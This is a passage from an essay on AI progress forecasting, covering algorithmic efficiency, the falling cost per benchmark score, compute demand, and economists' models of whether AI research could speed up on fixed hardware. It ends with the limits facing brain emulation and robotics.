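Kaplan judges that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and others, provides the best outside measurement. It estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient every year.

To get this number they first had to put different tests on one scale, because old models never took the new tests and new models get nearly full marks on the old ones. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its usual form:

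expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the tests have enough models in common, a computer can find the values of C, D and a that fit all the known scores, even though most models have scores on only some of the tests. The researchers could then compare how much training compute models from different years needed to reach the same capability.

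Outsiders usually have to guess the training compute. If McCandlish is right that they guess too high for Claude, and the error has grown with newer models, then algorithms have improved faster than measured. But a method that saves little computing in a small run may save much more in a large one, so part of the measured progress may depend on runs having grown.

One year of better algorithms contributes about as much as six and a half years of cheaper chips, if algorithms improve sixfold a year and the price of computing halves every 2.5 years. Cotra had expected hardware to contribute more than algorithms.

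### The price of a given score

Buyers care about the cost of running a model as well as training it. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47 per cent every quarter since 2023, which is equivalent to about a thirteenfold drop each year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures the fall in price using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For each benchmark, it compares the cheapest way of reaching a fixed score at different dates. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling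 Rapidly*, calls this a roughly 725-fold decline.

The science test is far from typical. At the average rate of thirteenfold a year, prices would fall about 47-fold over eighteen months, and the test's price fell about fifteen times as much. Developers can also train for well-known tests, which would make the price of a score fall faster than the price of useful work. But that effect would have to be enormous to explain most of a thirteenfold yearly drop.

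Cheaper chips explain little of this fall. Computing per dollar has grown 32 to 49 per cent a year, depending on the series, which accounts for between a ninth and a sixth of the total fall on a logarithmic scale. The rest must come from sources such as smaller models, better training, more efficient use of the chips and lower profit margins. A forecaster in 2005 who knew future hardware prices exactly would still have failed to predict most of the fall.

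### Why companies want more computing

Such savings have increased the demand for hardware. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its annualized spending therefore rose about 92-fold in less than three years, while each dollar also bought faster chips.

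Bigger training runs are only part of the explanation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is forty times as large as Google's run for PaLM in 2022, but it costs only around $35 million. This estimate assumes that a dollar buys 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, the late-2025 average, that the chips last five years at 40 per cent of peak speed, and that buildings, power and everything else double the price. A dollar then pays for about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Anthropic's spending of $10 billion in one quarter would cover nearly 300 such runs.

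Developers use much of their computing power to find out what to train. Kaplan credited algorithms with most of the progress, but in the same article he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments. Companies also use models to write training material for other models, and they build and test thousands of reinforcement learning tasks. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run. That developer would still need a great deal of hardware for the work that precedes the run.

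Longer reasoning also increases demand for computing power. A language model does roughly the same amount of computing for each word it produces, so a problem that takes 10,000 words of reasoning needs about a hundred times as much computing as a 100-word answer. Customers will pay for the extra computing when it turns a wrong answer into a right one.

People also want to run many copies of a useful program, whereas the buyer in the brain forecasts had one machine doing one person's work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist, assuming that they run on cheap models. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Falling prices encourage people to run more of them. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* compares this to the Jevons paradox, in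 which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption because many new uses become worth paying for.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five AI developers with the most resources together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power. Google and Meta together owned about a third, but used much of it for cloud customers and for recommending videos and posts.

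Supply has not easily kept up with demand, as the memory shortage of 2026 shows. American export controls restrict China's access to the best processors. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips there through Malaysia, which would be a sign that chips are still scarce in China.

Some of the limits are deliberate. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. None of the hardware forecasts accounted for developers choosing to delay training when they already had the chips.

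### Whether research can speed up on fixed hardware

Researchers disagree about what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks AI systems might improve AI algorithms so fast that progress would accelerate anyway, which it calls a software intelligence explosion. If this is possible, slower growth in the chip supply before 2050 might hardly matter. But it could still hold AI back, however many AI systems were doing research, if that research needed ever more experiments.

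Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the objection raised in its title and then argues against it. The objection is that machine learning research depends on experiments, which need computing power, so a million brilliant researchers waiting for the same cluster of chips would soon run out of useful things to do. A second part of the objection is that good ideas get harder to find, so the same number of experiments would produce less and less.

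Epoch AI put this in terms that economists use for factories, where workers and machines can partly replace each other. Applied to AI research, the formula is:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is the computing available for research, L is the amount of intellectual labour, and α sets the relative importance of K and L. Y, K and L all equal 1 today. The important number is ρ, which describes how well labour can substitute for computing. When ρ is negative, neither can fully replace the other, so adding labour alone eventually stops speeding up software progress.

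As an example, take ρ = −0.4, which Epoch AI got from a study of American manufacturing, and α = 0.5. Keep the hardware fixed at K = 1 and add a hundred times as much labour:

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × 100^(−0.4)]^(−2.5) = 0.579^(−2.5) = 3.9

Research goes 3.9 times as fast. With unlimited labour the second term vanishes, and the speed is 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7 times today's. Epoch AI concluded that a software explosion would "fizzle out" before algorithms had become even ten times as efficient. But small changes to ρ give very different results:

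| ρ | Speed with 100 times the labour | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 316 | No limit |

Forethought thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. In factory studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, but a software explosion would change it by many powers of ten. These studies also count workers without measuring whether they are getting cleverer. In an informal survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would become six times as fast if a company replaced all its researchers with people as good as its best one.

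Forethought's best argument is that computing is only a means of running experiments. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Forethought replies that the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips over the past ten years, so the number of such experiments has fallen, yet algorithms have kept improving.

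This reply is a good answer to the claim that only huge experiments count, but a weaker one to the broader objection, because researchers had rapidly growing hardware for all their smaller experiments during those ten years.

The ceiling also depends on α, which Forethought set at 0.5 for simplicity. If ρ stays at −0.4, unlimited labour makes research 56 times as fast when α is 0.2, but less than twice as fast when α is 0.8. Nobody has measured either number for AI research, so the formula is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for forecasting. Forethought estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

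### Methods that work only at large scale

A more recent objection to the record of algorithmic progress is that some improvements do little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If companies had been unable to build larger machines, they would have seen only the smaller gain.

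Forecasters use past progress to estimate r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Once AI systems do the research, better algorithms also provide more research effort. If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds more than enough research effort to produce the next, so progress accelerates; if r is below 1, progress slows down. Counting gains from larger machines as algorithmic progress makes the estimate of r too high.

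Davidson shows how a company could correct for this. Suppose it trained its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and the old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match the 2026 model. Efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. To measure the gain on fixed hardware, the company would use the new algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

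With these invented numbers, the correction lowers the growth rate by about a quarter. Davidson expects the real effect to be small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. He is guessing at the size of the correction, and he asks the companies to publish the data needed to measure it.

### What the speed-up at Anthropic shows

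In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers with access to internal information estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, where AI does much of the work. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

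Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

It is not a test of fixed hardware either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing, and that Anthropic would have done so. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli's estimate is below 50 per cent after allowing for the extra hardware. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

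labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Doubling both labour and computing doubles the speed of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it 1.46-fold. On fixed hardware, doubling the speed would take about 3.5 times the labour. A fourfold increase in research computing, with no extra labour, would raise the speed 1.9-fold. That is close to the whole acceleration METR found, and Anthropic's total spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. The comparison probably overstates hardware's contribution, since computing was also growing during the earlier period and ideas may have been getting harder to find.

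This model is the ρ = 0 case of the economists' formula, so it assumes no ceiling. It can help estimate how much each factor contributed to past progress, but it can't show whether research would stall if new chips stopped arriving. Finding out would require observing a laboratory with rapidly improving AI researchers and no new hardware, and no leading company has offered to try this.

### Work that is hard to check

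Computing helps most where a program can check whether an answer is right, which is why reinforcement learning has worked well in coding and mathematics. A computer can run code against tests or check each step of a proof, and so provide millions of corrections without a human teacher. A decision such as which research direction to pursue is much harder to check, because the result may take years to appear and people may still disagree about it.

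METR's November tests included work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These are only two tasks, and models have been improving at most things. Still, they suggest that more hardware helps less where nobody has a good way to use it to generate feedback. This is a milder version of McCarthy's complaint that researchers did not know what to program, because they now have a general method, though it depends on that feedback.

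### Brain emulation still lacks data

Brain emulation has benefited much less from cheap computing, because it has to start with measurements of a real brain.

In a 2025 review, Zanichelli and colleagues found that a single graphics processor can simulate an entire nervous system the size of an insect's. Researchers have also used large clusters to run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, with simplified neurons. A simulation can reach these sizes without reproducing a brain's behavior, and nobody has shown that these ones behave like any particular brain.

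Researchers have produced several complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, and the cost of mapping a neuron's connections has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on fish larvae. But at $100 per neuron, mapping the 100 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $10 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and more complicated, and people still have to correct many of the computer's mistakes in tracing them. Imaging even a small mammal's brain can produce an exabyte (a million terabytes) of images.

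Recording neural activity is harder. Researchers can record about a hundred times as much data from living neurons as they could in 2008, and can now follow roughly a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. No method has yet captured every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Recordings alone are often not enough, because many different models can fit them, so researchers also have to stimulate neurons and see what changes.

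A hundredfold improvement in processors would do little to solve these problems. Computing has helped indirectly, because AI programs that trace neurons through the images are one reason for the fall in cost. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a lack of money and staff may be limiting the field as much as the difficulty of the science.

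### Moravec's robots

Moravec forecast robots, but most of AI's successes since 2023 have been programs without bodies. By his estimate of the brain's computing power, the speed of affordable computers is no longer the main obstacle.

Slow feedback is an especially bad problem for robots. If one attempt at picking up a cup takes ten seconds, a single robot needs about four months to make a million attempts, without breaks for repairs, and a faster processor does not shorten that time. A thousand robots could finish in under three hours, but somebody has to buy them, maintain them and pick up the dropped cups. Practising in simulation avoids this and allows more computing power to provide more practice, provided that the simulated cups slip and break like real ones. Language models began with a great advantage because people had already written an enormous amount of text for other reasons,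 while no similar record existed of how people use their hands.
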